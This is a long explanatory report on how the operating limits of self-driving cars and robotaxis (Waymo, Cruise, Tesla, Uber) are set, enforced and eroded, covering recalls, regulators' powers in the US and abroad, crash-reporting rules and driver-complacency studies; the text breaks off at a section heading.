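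In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Under the deferred prosecution agreement, federal prosecutors would drop the charge if Cruise met the terms for three years. The admission does not directly contradict Quinn Emanuel's finding about intent, which concerned the spoken briefings on 3 October, but it makes the explanation that blamed an unsupervised paralegal look inadequate.

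General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business on 10 December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. It moved Cruise's technical work into its own driver-assistance programme. The consent order was little more than two months old, so there was almost no time to see whether the order's benchmarks would make Cruise shrink its service when its cars performed badly.

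## What happens when conditions change inside a robotaxi's service area?

Taxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, have no driver to notice when conditions change, so the company has to keep them within their operating domain by other means. Between September 2025 and November 2026, its cars passed stopped school buses, blocked junctions during a power cut, drove into floodwater and entered closed freeway lanes. Each time, the cars were inside the service area and the problem was a temporary condition. Tesla's driverless service has a much shorter record, and federal regulators are already examining two aspects of it.

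### How a fleet keeps to its own limits

Waymo uses the term "approved scope of operation" for the conditions in which its cars may drive, in effect their operational design domain. It enforces this scope partly with a geofence, and can close a road to the whole fleet by editing the map. It also uses weather controls to keep cars away from certain places at risky times. Because Waymo owns every car, it can make such changes within hours, without relying on customers to install an update or read a manual.

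A car's sensors have to detect whatever the map does not show. If the software's confidence is low, the car can request help from a remote assistance agent, a person who gives information or advice but does not drive. As a last resort, Waymo can suspend service in a city.

All of these controls need information that may be missing or late. The map can be out of date, as Ford's was in Philadelphia, and a forecast for a whole district can't identify the dip in one road where water collects. A remote agent can help only if the car sends a request, the connection works and the agent answers correctly.

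### School buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped but then drove on while the signals were still showing. By late November, the school district in Austin had documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Public schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

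Waymo explained the cause in a filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear a path.

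In this case, Waymo's declared domain covered more than its cars could handle competently. The case was unusual because the update had made the cars worse at something they already had to do, while the declared domain, including its streets and hours, stayed the same.

Engineers identified the fault in October, and Waymo installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. In December, it recalled 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software. It knew of 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions.

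The school district had asked for a narrower domain that kept Waymo cars off the road at the usual pick-up and drop-off times. Its lawyer complained that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which offered reassurance about its software updates, according to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some cars did not receive the update until 17 November, so those five violations don't prove that it failed. On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times or planned to (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It said the update had already made its cars "better than human drivers" around school buses, FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary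 software recall* reports.

The violations continued. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

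In this case, the car stopped and asked the right question, but the agent gave the wrong answer. Better driving software would have helped only if the car had not needed to ask or had been able to reject the answer. Waymo's comparison with human drivers has some basis, since five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy had worked. It said most of the incidents had occurred after November 2025, so they probably include many beyond the 19 in the district's letter, which NHTSA had received by 24 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). The lack of citations may reflect a real improvement, but some violations don't lead to citations.

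### The San Francisco power cut

A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and many traffic lights went dark. Some Waymo cars stopped at the lights with their hazard lights flashing. Others stopped in the middle of junctions, and drivers had to swerve around them, Fortune (2025) reported.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where vehicles take turns, but a car would occasionally ask for confirmation before proceeding. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), the company said its cars had successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day.

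Asking for confirmation is sensible when one traffic light fails, but in a large power cut many cars meet dark signals at once, and even occasional requests could overwhelm the people answering them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks. Some cars may therefore have been unable to reach anyone.

Waymo was slow to suspend service, its last resort. The power cut began at about 1:09 p.m., according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025), but Mission Local (2025) reported that Waymo did not announce the suspension until a little after 7 p.m. The cars were back on the road the next afternoon.

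This looks most like an unplanned state inside the domain, though the problem lay more in the fleet than in any one car. Each car could handle a dark signal, but Waymo apparently had not planned for so many cars needing help at once. If Waymo's declared domain required a working data connection, a condition that ISO's standard allows makers to include, any car that lost its connection would instead have been outside its domain.

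Stopping may be a reasonable minimal risk condition for a single car that can't handle the conditions. But during an earthquake or a fire, hundreds of stopped cars could block ambulances and people trying to leave. Waymo promised a software update to help its cars deal with power cuts, but only another large power cut would test the update properly.

### Floods and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed the car and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather controls and map changes that same day to exclude conditions with a higher risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road, while it worked on a permanent remedy.

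The declared domain had again included conditions the cars could not handle. This time, Waymo narrowed the domain first and left the software fix for later. Its recent recalls have included both kinds of remedy.

| Subject of recall | Vehicles | Remedy | Later incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | New software | More violations; NHTSA is reviewing the remedy |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Limits by weather and map; permanent remedy to follow | Cars stuck on flooded streets in November |
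| Freeway roadworks, June 2026 | 3,871 | Less freeway driving, then new software | Eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway driving; permanent remedy to follow | Too early to tell |
| Police hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | New software | Too early to tell |

In November 2026, after the limits prompted by the San Antonio flood were in place, several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco during a storm and caused traffic jams, and the company paused service there (Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The recall concerned higher-speed roads, so its limits may not have applied to those streets.

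Waymo's cars began driving onto closed freeway slip roads or into closed freeway lanes in April 2026, with one incident on the 11th and five on the 19th, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said this happened because the software sometimes failed to recognise roadworks and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. After more such incidents on 18 May, Waymo restricted freeway driving. From 16 June, it installed software meant to detect and avoid construction zones, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the federal recall entry.

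In early November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the hard shoulder. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of the danger to construction workers. *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, by KQED, reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every market, its second halt to freeway rides in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo said the closed-lane incidents that led to its November recall caused no collisions or injuries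 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Either Waymo's domain excludes closed lanes and these cars were being used outside it, or it covers the whole freeway and was wider than the cars' competence. As with Uber and jaywalkers, it makes little practical difference which is true, because a car cannot obey a rule about something it does not recognise. A ban on all freeways is much easier to enforce, since the map shows where they are, but it also rules out every freeway trip, including the great majority with no roadworks on the route. No equally reliable rule exists for floods, because the map cannot show where water will collect during a storm.

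### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab, a two-seat taxi, in Austin on 3 September 2026. The Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so a passenger cannot take over if the car meets something it cannot handle.

The same day, NHTSA opened an audit covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. Tesla had certified that the Cybercab met all applicable federal safety standards. NHTSA (2026) is examining the data behind that certification and how far it relied on Tesla's decision that some standards did not apply. NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026) explains that the standards typically require the controls the car lacks. The audit concerns the vehicle's equipment, not where or when it can drive, so it doesn't fit any of the three kinds of failure.

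The second federal inquiry is more relevant to the operating domain. On 23 September, NHTSA received a petition, with links to three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, both Cybercabs and Model Ys, break the speed limit in active school zones. The agency opened a file on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition, and the file lists no crashes or injuries (NHTSA, 2026).

A school zone's lower limit typically applies only at certain times, so a car cannot determine the speed limit from its location alone. If the allegation is correct, Tesla let its cars use those streets at times when they did not reliably slow down, so its domain was wider than the cars' competence. Tesla could improve the software or keep the cars away at those times, as the Austin school district asked Waymo to do.

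Cybercabs had eight crashes in roughly their first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's Turkish report *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* states that only four happened in driverless taxi service, none at more than about 8 km/h. The two crashes with reported injuries happened during faster tests with a test driver on board. Without the number of miles driven, these figures don't show whether Cybercabs crash more often than other cars, and the counts alone don't give enough detail to classify the crashes by kind of failure.

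### Rare failures and average safety

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance, Rivers reports. If the figure is even roughly right, the incidents involving buses, floods and freeways are exceptions in a service that is much safer than ordinary driving.

Waymo produced this figure itself, and it depends on what the company counted as serious and which human drivers it used for comparison. A fair comparison would match the streets, times of day and weather, since robotaxis drive only where and when their makers allow. Waymo has enough mileage for a meaningful comparison. Its system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that autumn, according to NHTSA. Tesla's driverless fleet is too new to have a comparable record.

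A crash rate also leaves out most of the failures described here. The 12 school bus citations came over about seven weeks, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles at that pace. None involved a collision, so none would affect Waymo's crash rate. Miles are also a poor measure of this risk, because a car can make the mistake only when it meets a stopped school bus. The number of those encounters would be a better basis for comparison.

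Even a failure that causes crashes may hardly change the overall crash rate if it is rare. If one type of situation accounts for 0.1% of human drivers' serious crashes, a robotaxi could crash ten times as often as people do in that situation, and its overall advantage would fall only from 95% to about 94%.

The average supports Waymo's refusal to suspend its whole service, because a suspension would leave some passengers travelling with more dangerous human drivers. It is weaker evidence against the Austin school district's request to keep the cars off the road only at pick-up and drop-off times. That request should be judged by comparing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers pass stopped school buses. Waymo said in December 2025 that its cars were already better than people at this, but a year later NHTSA was still investigating whether the software had fixed the problem.

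## Who sets an automated vehicle's limits, and who enforces them?

Almost everywhere, the maker sets an automated vehicle's limits. Countries, and states within the US, differ mainly in whether someone else has to approve those limits before the vehicle goes on the road. Tesla and Ford didn't need approval for the domains of Autopilot and BlueCruise in the US, but a company that wants to run driverless taxis in California does need approval for its domain. American authorities use most of their other powers only after something has gone wrong.

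### The maker and the person in charge

During a trip, only the software and the person supervising it can enforce a limit. The software can block activation on roads outside its limits, but American law doesn't require the maker of a Level 2 system to program it that way. A driver who knows the limit and wants to respect it can leave the system off. A fleet operator such as Waymo can also close a road to all its cars or suspend service in a city.

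After a crash, the maker can change the software in every car, often within days, and usually holds the best data about what happened. It also has a commercial reason to keep the domain wide, because a system that works in more places is worth more to customers.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium wants makers to describe a vehicle's operating domain in enough detail for regulators and road operators as well as customers, but this is industry guidance that makers can ignore.

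### What federal law checks before sale

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet NHTSA's safety standards, "subject to oversight from the agency to confirm compliance", as NHTSA put it when it opened its audit of Tesla's Cybercab. The agency does not have to approve a model before it goes on sale. Its standards cover matters such as brakes, mirrors and crash protection, and none tests whether driving software can handle the domain its maker has declared. Tesla could therefore start selling Autopilot without any federal check on where it would run.

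Outsiders have little chance of checking a certification. NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions about the Cybercab, and the public version of Tesla's answer contains no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

A maker whose vehicle does not meet the standards can apply for an exemption. According to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026), the main programme, Part 555, allows the maker to sell up to 2,500 such vehicles a year for two or three years. The maker has to show that the vehicles are as safe as compliant ones and that the exemption is in the public interest. NHTSA can attach conditions to the exemption. According to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, NHTSA granted an exemption to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and expects Zoox's operational design domain to change over time under the agency's continuing oversight.

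If a maker asks for an exemption for a robotaxi without a steering wheel, the federal government may set conditions on how the vehicle operates. A maker that instead certifies that the vehicle complies, as Tesla did, avoids those conditions, although its driving software may be no better. Congress could close this gap, but in June 2026 Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) still described the path to a comprehensive federal framework as uncertain.

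### Defects and recommendations

NHTSA's strongest power is over defects. It can demand documents, investigate, and compel a recall of a vehicle that poses an unreasonable risk, even one that meets every standard. The agency has used this power against weak limits, most prominently in the investigation that led to Tesla's recall 23V-838.

NHTSA's current investigation of Full Self-Driving goes further. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) defines the suspected problem as a failure of the software that should detect poor visibility and warn the driver. If NHTSA concludes that this failure is a defect, it will in effect have required one system to monitor one of its own limits. Other makers would not have to do the same until NHTSA investigated them too or wrote a general rule.

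Enforcement through defect investigations is slow. More than two years passed between the opening of the Autopilot investigation and the recall. The carmaker also designs the remedy. The NTSB can be more direct about what should change, as when it asked six carmakers to make their systems work only on suitable roads, but it has no power over a company that does not reply.

### The question on the crash form

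NHTSA learns of many crashes through an order it first issued in June 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), has been in force since 16 June 2025 and covers both Level 2 systems and automated driving systems. The companies named in it must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user.

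The company has five days to report the crash after learning of it. Makers and operators of automated driving systems must also report crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, and must report many minor crashes monthly. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 a day, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The form still has a field for whether the vehicle was within its ODD. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), which defines the fields in the public data, lists the possible answers as "Yes", "No, see Narrative" and "Unknown, see Narrative". But the company may claim that its answer, the software version or the narrative is confidential business information, and anything it claims is redacted from the public data. A redaction doesn't mean that NHTSA has accepted the claim.

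Tesla makes that claim on "virtually all" of its driver-assistance reports, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert's exact figure of 99.9% is for redacted narratives, and the rate for the ODD question may differ. Tesla files roughly 85% of the industry's driver-assistance reports, nearly 4,000 so far, so the public cannot see the ODD answer for most reported Level 2 crashes. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives. Tesla's large share doesn't show that its systems are more dangerous, because its customers probably drive more miles with them on.

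The Washington Post went to court to obtain Tesla's answers. In April 2026, a federal judge accepted that disclosing software versions and crash narratives would cause competitive harm, but found that NHTSA had not shown the same for the ODD answers, according to Mealey's summary, *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). In September, Lambert found that the ODD field was still blacked out. Even if Tesla's answers become public, readers who see a "No" without the crash narrative would not know whether the car was on the wrong road or in fog.

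Tesla has argued that disclosure would harm it financially by letting competitors judge its progress. This may be true of software versions, but it is harder to believe of a one-word answer about whether a car was being used where its maker said it should be, particularly when the maker publishes its recommended conditions in the manual.

Tesla's robotaxis suggest that secrecy can also hurt the company that wants it. For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems to redact every crash narrative. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reports that Tesla released all 17 narratives in May 2026. In several of the crashes, another driver had run into a stationary Tesla. In two more worrying cases, the car had stopped and the safety monitor on board had asked for help. A remote operator then took over and drove the car into a metal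 fence in one case and a construction barricade in the other. A yes-or-no answer about the operating domain would not have revealed how any of these crashes happened.

A company also has to know about a crash before it can report it. Consumer Reports points out in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that Ford learned of the fatal San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a social media post, and of the one in Philadelphia after a month, when NTSB investigators called. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise but had not set up that programme to send crash data. Consumer Reports wants any maker that can monitor its vehicles to be required to find and report their crashes.

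In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, NHTSA left the order unchanged and declined to divide the ODD question into more detailed categories, saying it can ask for those details in a follow-up investigation. It also said it cannot release confidential answers to third parties, including state governments. A state deciding whether to restrict a company's cars may therefore have to get the answer from the company. The order expires in April 2028, but NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

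The agency has some reason to keep the form simple. It expects about 9,574 reports a year from around 110 companies, and NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) estimates that three quarters of the reports need only 15 minutes of an analyst's time. The form is there to pick out crashes that deserve a closer look. But it would add little work to put the ODD answer on the order's list of fields that a company must update when it learns something new. Currently, a company that first answers "Unknown" and later finds that the car was outside its domain has to file an update only if something on the list, such as the narrative, has changed too.

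Even with full disclosure, the company would still define the domain and decide whether the car was inside it. Uber could truthfully have answered "Yes" for Tempe, and so could Cruise for San Francisco. Tesla has told the NTSB that ODD limits don't apply to Level 2 systems, so the meaning of a "Yes" from Tesla is unclear. Still, the answers would help separate crashes inside a domain from those outside it, which nobody outside NHTSA and the companies can currently count.

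### Arizona's welcome and California's permits

Uber moved its test cars to Arizona partly because California revoked their registrations in December 2016, after the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had ordered state agencies in 2015 to support testing. The state did not require a special permit for tests with a person at the wheel, and it neither approved an operating domain nor asked how a company would keep its operators attentive.

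Ducey issued a second order on 1 March 2018, less than three weeks before Elaine Herzberg's death. It required companies testing without anyone on board to declare that their cars could obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition. Uber did not have to make this declaration because its car had an operator. Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, so Arizona had the power to stop the company, but it had not set any conditions that might have prompted it to act earlier.

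The NTSB recommended that Arizona require each developer to submit an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and have experts evaluate it before granting a permit. The experts could have asked why Uber had removed the second operator and switched off Volvo's emergency braking. They might also have missed both changes if Uber had not mentioned them.

California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the vehicles to the public. Since 2018, a company applying for deployment has had to state its ODD and certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside it. The company needs the DMV's approval to widen that domain. A robotaxi service like Cruise's also needs a CPUC permit.

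| | Arizona, March 2018 | California's deployment permit |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the domain | The company, for its own use | The company, in its application |
| Who approves it | Nobody | The DMV |
| Must the car refuse to drive itself outside it? | No state rule | Yes, the company must certify this |
| What the state can do after a crash | Suspend testing | Suspend or revoke the permit, or restrict the domain |

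California has considerable power over driverless services that are already running. The DMV took Cruise's driverless cars off the road in 2023 and removed freeways from Waymo's operating domain in November 2026. Since July 2026, state law has also let police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Emergency officials can order a company to keep its fleet out of an area, and the company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its cars. This should help in a fire or an earthquake if the cars still have a connection.

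The permit has two weaknesses. The DMV relies largely on what the company tells it, which is why Cruise's silence about the dragging mattered. The permit also applies only to Level 3 and above, so Tesla can sell Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to Californians without submitting an operating domain to anyone.

### California's case against two names

The DMV also licenses car manufacturers and dealers, and state law forbids them to advertise misleadingly. In November 2023 it used this power over Tesla's marketing of its driver assistance, filing accusations against the company's manufacturer and dealer licences, according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*. The DMV argued that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla ran the advertisements, and still couldn't.

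An administrative law judge agreed that Tesla had misled drivers and proposed suspending its licence to sell cars for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the California DMV adopted the judge's findings against both "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), but gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before any penalty. Fox Business reports a deadline of 60 days, while Associated Press' *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026) reports 90.

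Tesla complied and kept its licences. By 17 February 2026 it had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already changed the name "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise.

The threat of losing sales in California made Tesla change its wording, which Christopher Hart's objection to the name Autopilot had failed to do since 2017. The new wording may help new buyers understand that they have to watch the road. But the case changed nothing else. Autopilot still runs on the same roads, and people who bought their cars earlier have already learned what to expect from it.

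### What courts can do

A court can make a company pay for failing to enforce its limits, as the jury did in the Benavides case. A lawsuit can also bring out evidence that regulators have not published. The Washington Post reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers in Benavides believed data from the crashed car would be damaging to Tesla, and that a hacker who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart was confident of finding it.

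The verdict came more than six years after the crash. The prospect of more damages awards may persuade a company to install a geofence, but an award does not require it to. Criminal charges have so far been more likely to fall on the person in the car than on the company. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez but not Uber.

### Approval before sale

Europe and many other markets use type approval, in which a government authority must approve a design before the maker can sell it. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, was the first international type-approval rule for a Level 3 system. It covers automated lane keeping, originally at up to 60 km/h and since 2023 at up to 130 km/h.

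Regulation 157 sets part of the operating domain by law. The system may switch on only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier or similar separation between the two directions of traffic. A lock that followed this rule would have kept Autopilot from running on the road at Key Largo. The maker declares the other situations in which the car will hand back control, and the approval authority and its appointed testers check them. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must stop itself.

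The regulation permits the system only where pedestrians are banned, but it also requires the car to avoid hitting a pedestrian who walks across in plain view, a possibility Uber overlooked. Approval therefore includes both a rule about where the system may run and a test of what it can do there.

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 cover automated driving much more broadly, so they cannot prescribe one type of road. The manufacturer defines the operating domain, and an authority audits the manufacturer's safety case and runs tests. Under the UN guidelines that the drafters worked from, a system should recognise the boundaries of its domain and not start outside it. Countries that rely on self-certification, including the US, have to write the rules into national law before the rules are binding there.

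Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally in the places and circumstances where it is meant to do so. A company takes legal responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives. The Act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised vehicle in a way that could make people think it can drive itself, so British prosecutors would not need to use a dealer's licence as California did. Much of the detail depends on further regulations, and in 2025 the government was aiming to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

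China has approved Level 3 cars within narrow domains. Under a pilot scheme that four government bodies announced in November 2023, makers propose the operating conditions, and the authorities assess the car before allowing it onto specified roads. In December 2025, the industry ministry approved the first two models. One could drive itself in traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and the other on certain roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h.

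| Rules | Who defines the domain | Who tests it | Must the system refuse to operate outside it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | The regulation sets road type and top speed; the maker adds the rest | Approval authority and its appointed testers | Yes |
| UN rules of 2026 | The maker, in its safety case | The maker; an authority audits the evidence and runs tests | Yes, according to the guidelines behind them |
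| UK Act of 2024 | The company proposes; the government authorises | The government, partly on the company's evidence | Left to the detailed requirements |
| China's Level 3 pilot | The maker proposes; the authorities specify roads and speeds | The maker, then outside testers | Yes |

Prior approval lets a regulator object before anyone is hurt. But it can also delay a system that would have prevented crashes, and tests cannot cover every situation a car will meet. The findings may also stay secret. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that the Netherlands assessed Tesla's driver assistance under UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems, and has sealed the file, so European drivers may be unable to find out what the authority learned about the system's limits.

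### Powers and gaps

| Enforcer | Power | Timing | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's software | Refuses to start, warns, slows or stops | Before a crash | At Level 2 in the US, the maker can leave the lock out |
| Driver or operator | Leaves the system off or takes over | Before | May not know the limit or be watching |
| NHTSA, standards | Sets vehicle requirements; can attach conditions to exemptions | Before | No standard tests the declared domain |
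| NHTSA, defects | Investigates and compels recalls | Mostly after | Takes years; the maker designs the remedy |
| NHTSA, crash reports | Requires companies to say whether the car was within its ODD | After | Companies can claim that the answer is confidential |
| NTSB | Finds causes and recommends changes | After | Cannot compel anyone |
| California's permit agencies | Approve, restrict or suspend a driverless service | Before and after | Depend on the company's information; no permit needed at Level 2 |
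| Courts | Award damages, punish, bring out evidence | After | Slow; damages do not impose a lock |
| California DMV, advertising | Can suspend a licence to make or sell cars | After the advertising begins | Changes the wording, not the software |
| Type-approval authorities abroad | Refuse or withdraw approval | Before and after | Tests cannot cover everything; files may stay secret |

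## How do operating limits erode?

A written limit can stay the same while people gradually stop keeping to it. Drivers watch the road less because the system usually works, and breaches that cause no harm come to seem safe. Companies remove protections to save money or cover more miles, advertise more than the manual allows, and release software that operates in new conditions. Experiments and recordings of real driving give fairly good evidence that drivers' attention slips. Evidence for the other explanations comes mostly from individual accidents, some in spaceflight, shipping and the armed forces.

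### Watching a machine that usually works

Long before cars could steer themselves, psychologists expected people supervising automation to lose attention. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated what they could and left operators to watch for faults and take over. Vigilance experiments had already shown that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to something on which very little happens.

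Taking over is also hard because it usually happens when something has gone wrong. The person then needs more skill than in normal operation but has had less practice. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas a driver may have only a few seconds. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most investment in training.

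Plant managers tried to keep operators alert by making them log instrument readings, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a driver can nudge a steering wheel without paying attention to the road.

The NTSB calls this loss of attention "automation complacency" and warns that it affects test operators as well as ordinary drivers. It can lead to both unintended mind-wandering and deliberate misuse, so banning phones addresses only part of the problem.

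In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people each make five 25-minute city drives in a simulator over about two weeks. The simulated car drove hands-free and warned people who looked away for five seconds straight, or for ten seconds out of thirty. For 22 participants, the system handled every situation until the last drive. For the other 23, every drive included five situations the system couldn't handle, such as heavy rain or a post van to steer around, and each time it gave four seconds' notice and switched off. Near the end of the last drive, the car failed to respond to a 10 km/h sign and a construction barrier beyond it, and gave no warning.

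| | No announced limits | Announced limits |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 23 |
| Average trust score | 3.54 | 3.21 |
| Intervened only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

People who had encountered announced limits reacted sooner to the unannounced failure. This suggests that a system that occasionally announces it has reached a limit keeps its supervisor more ready to react than one that seems to have no limits. But the researchers ran the two groups months apart instead of assigning people at random. The first group also trusted the system more before its first drive, so experience of the limits cannot explain the whole difference.

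The failure also came only once, at the end, so the experiment cannot show that reactions got worse with use. Participants' trust before each drive rose over the five sessions, but the share of time they spent looking away stayed at about 20%, perhaps because the warnings kept it from rising. Even with those warnings, 12 of the 45 participants hit the barrier or came close to it, although an attentive driver had almost six seconds to respond after reaching the sign.

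Recordings from real roads show how drivers adapt to the warnings. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation while they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The researchers came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts to apply force to the wheel.

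| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts for the rest of the trip | 9 | 1 |
| Alerts that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car escalated its alerts. By the fourth week, they set off more first-stage alerts but responded before these escalated, and they took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after an alert ended. In the seconds around first-stage alerts, the share of time they spent looking away from the road rose by nine percentage points, as did the share they spent doing other things. In 126 alerts, drivers used a knee or another part of the body instead of their hands to satisfy the sensor.

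Mueller and colleagues saw the same figures as partly good news, because the warnings changed behaviour and long lapses became rarer. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall in lockouts mostly reflects that driver's behaviour over the month. The study covers only the seconds around each alert, does not compare the results with unaided driving, and cannot show whether many short lapses are more dangerous than a few long ones.

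IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study of 29 volunteers who each drove a Volvo S90 for a month. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Volvo's Pilot Assist on than when driving unaided. Volvo updated the software twice during the research, which divided the volunteers into three groups. The first two groups became more distracted in the second half of their month. From the beginning, the third group was distracted more than 30% of the time that the system was on. Some drivers may have switched the system on because they wanted to do something else, so the comparison does not prove that automation caused all the extra distraction.

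IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) describes an earlier field study with a similar result. Another earlier study, reported by InsideEVs, examined 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off and found that they had looked away from the road more while it was on. That sample covers only moments when drivers chose to take over, so it may not represent the rest of the trip.

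None of these studies measured crashes on real roads. Together they show that supervision probably weakens within weeks, across different cars and kinds of monitoring, but they do not establish how much danger this adds.

### When nothing goes wrong

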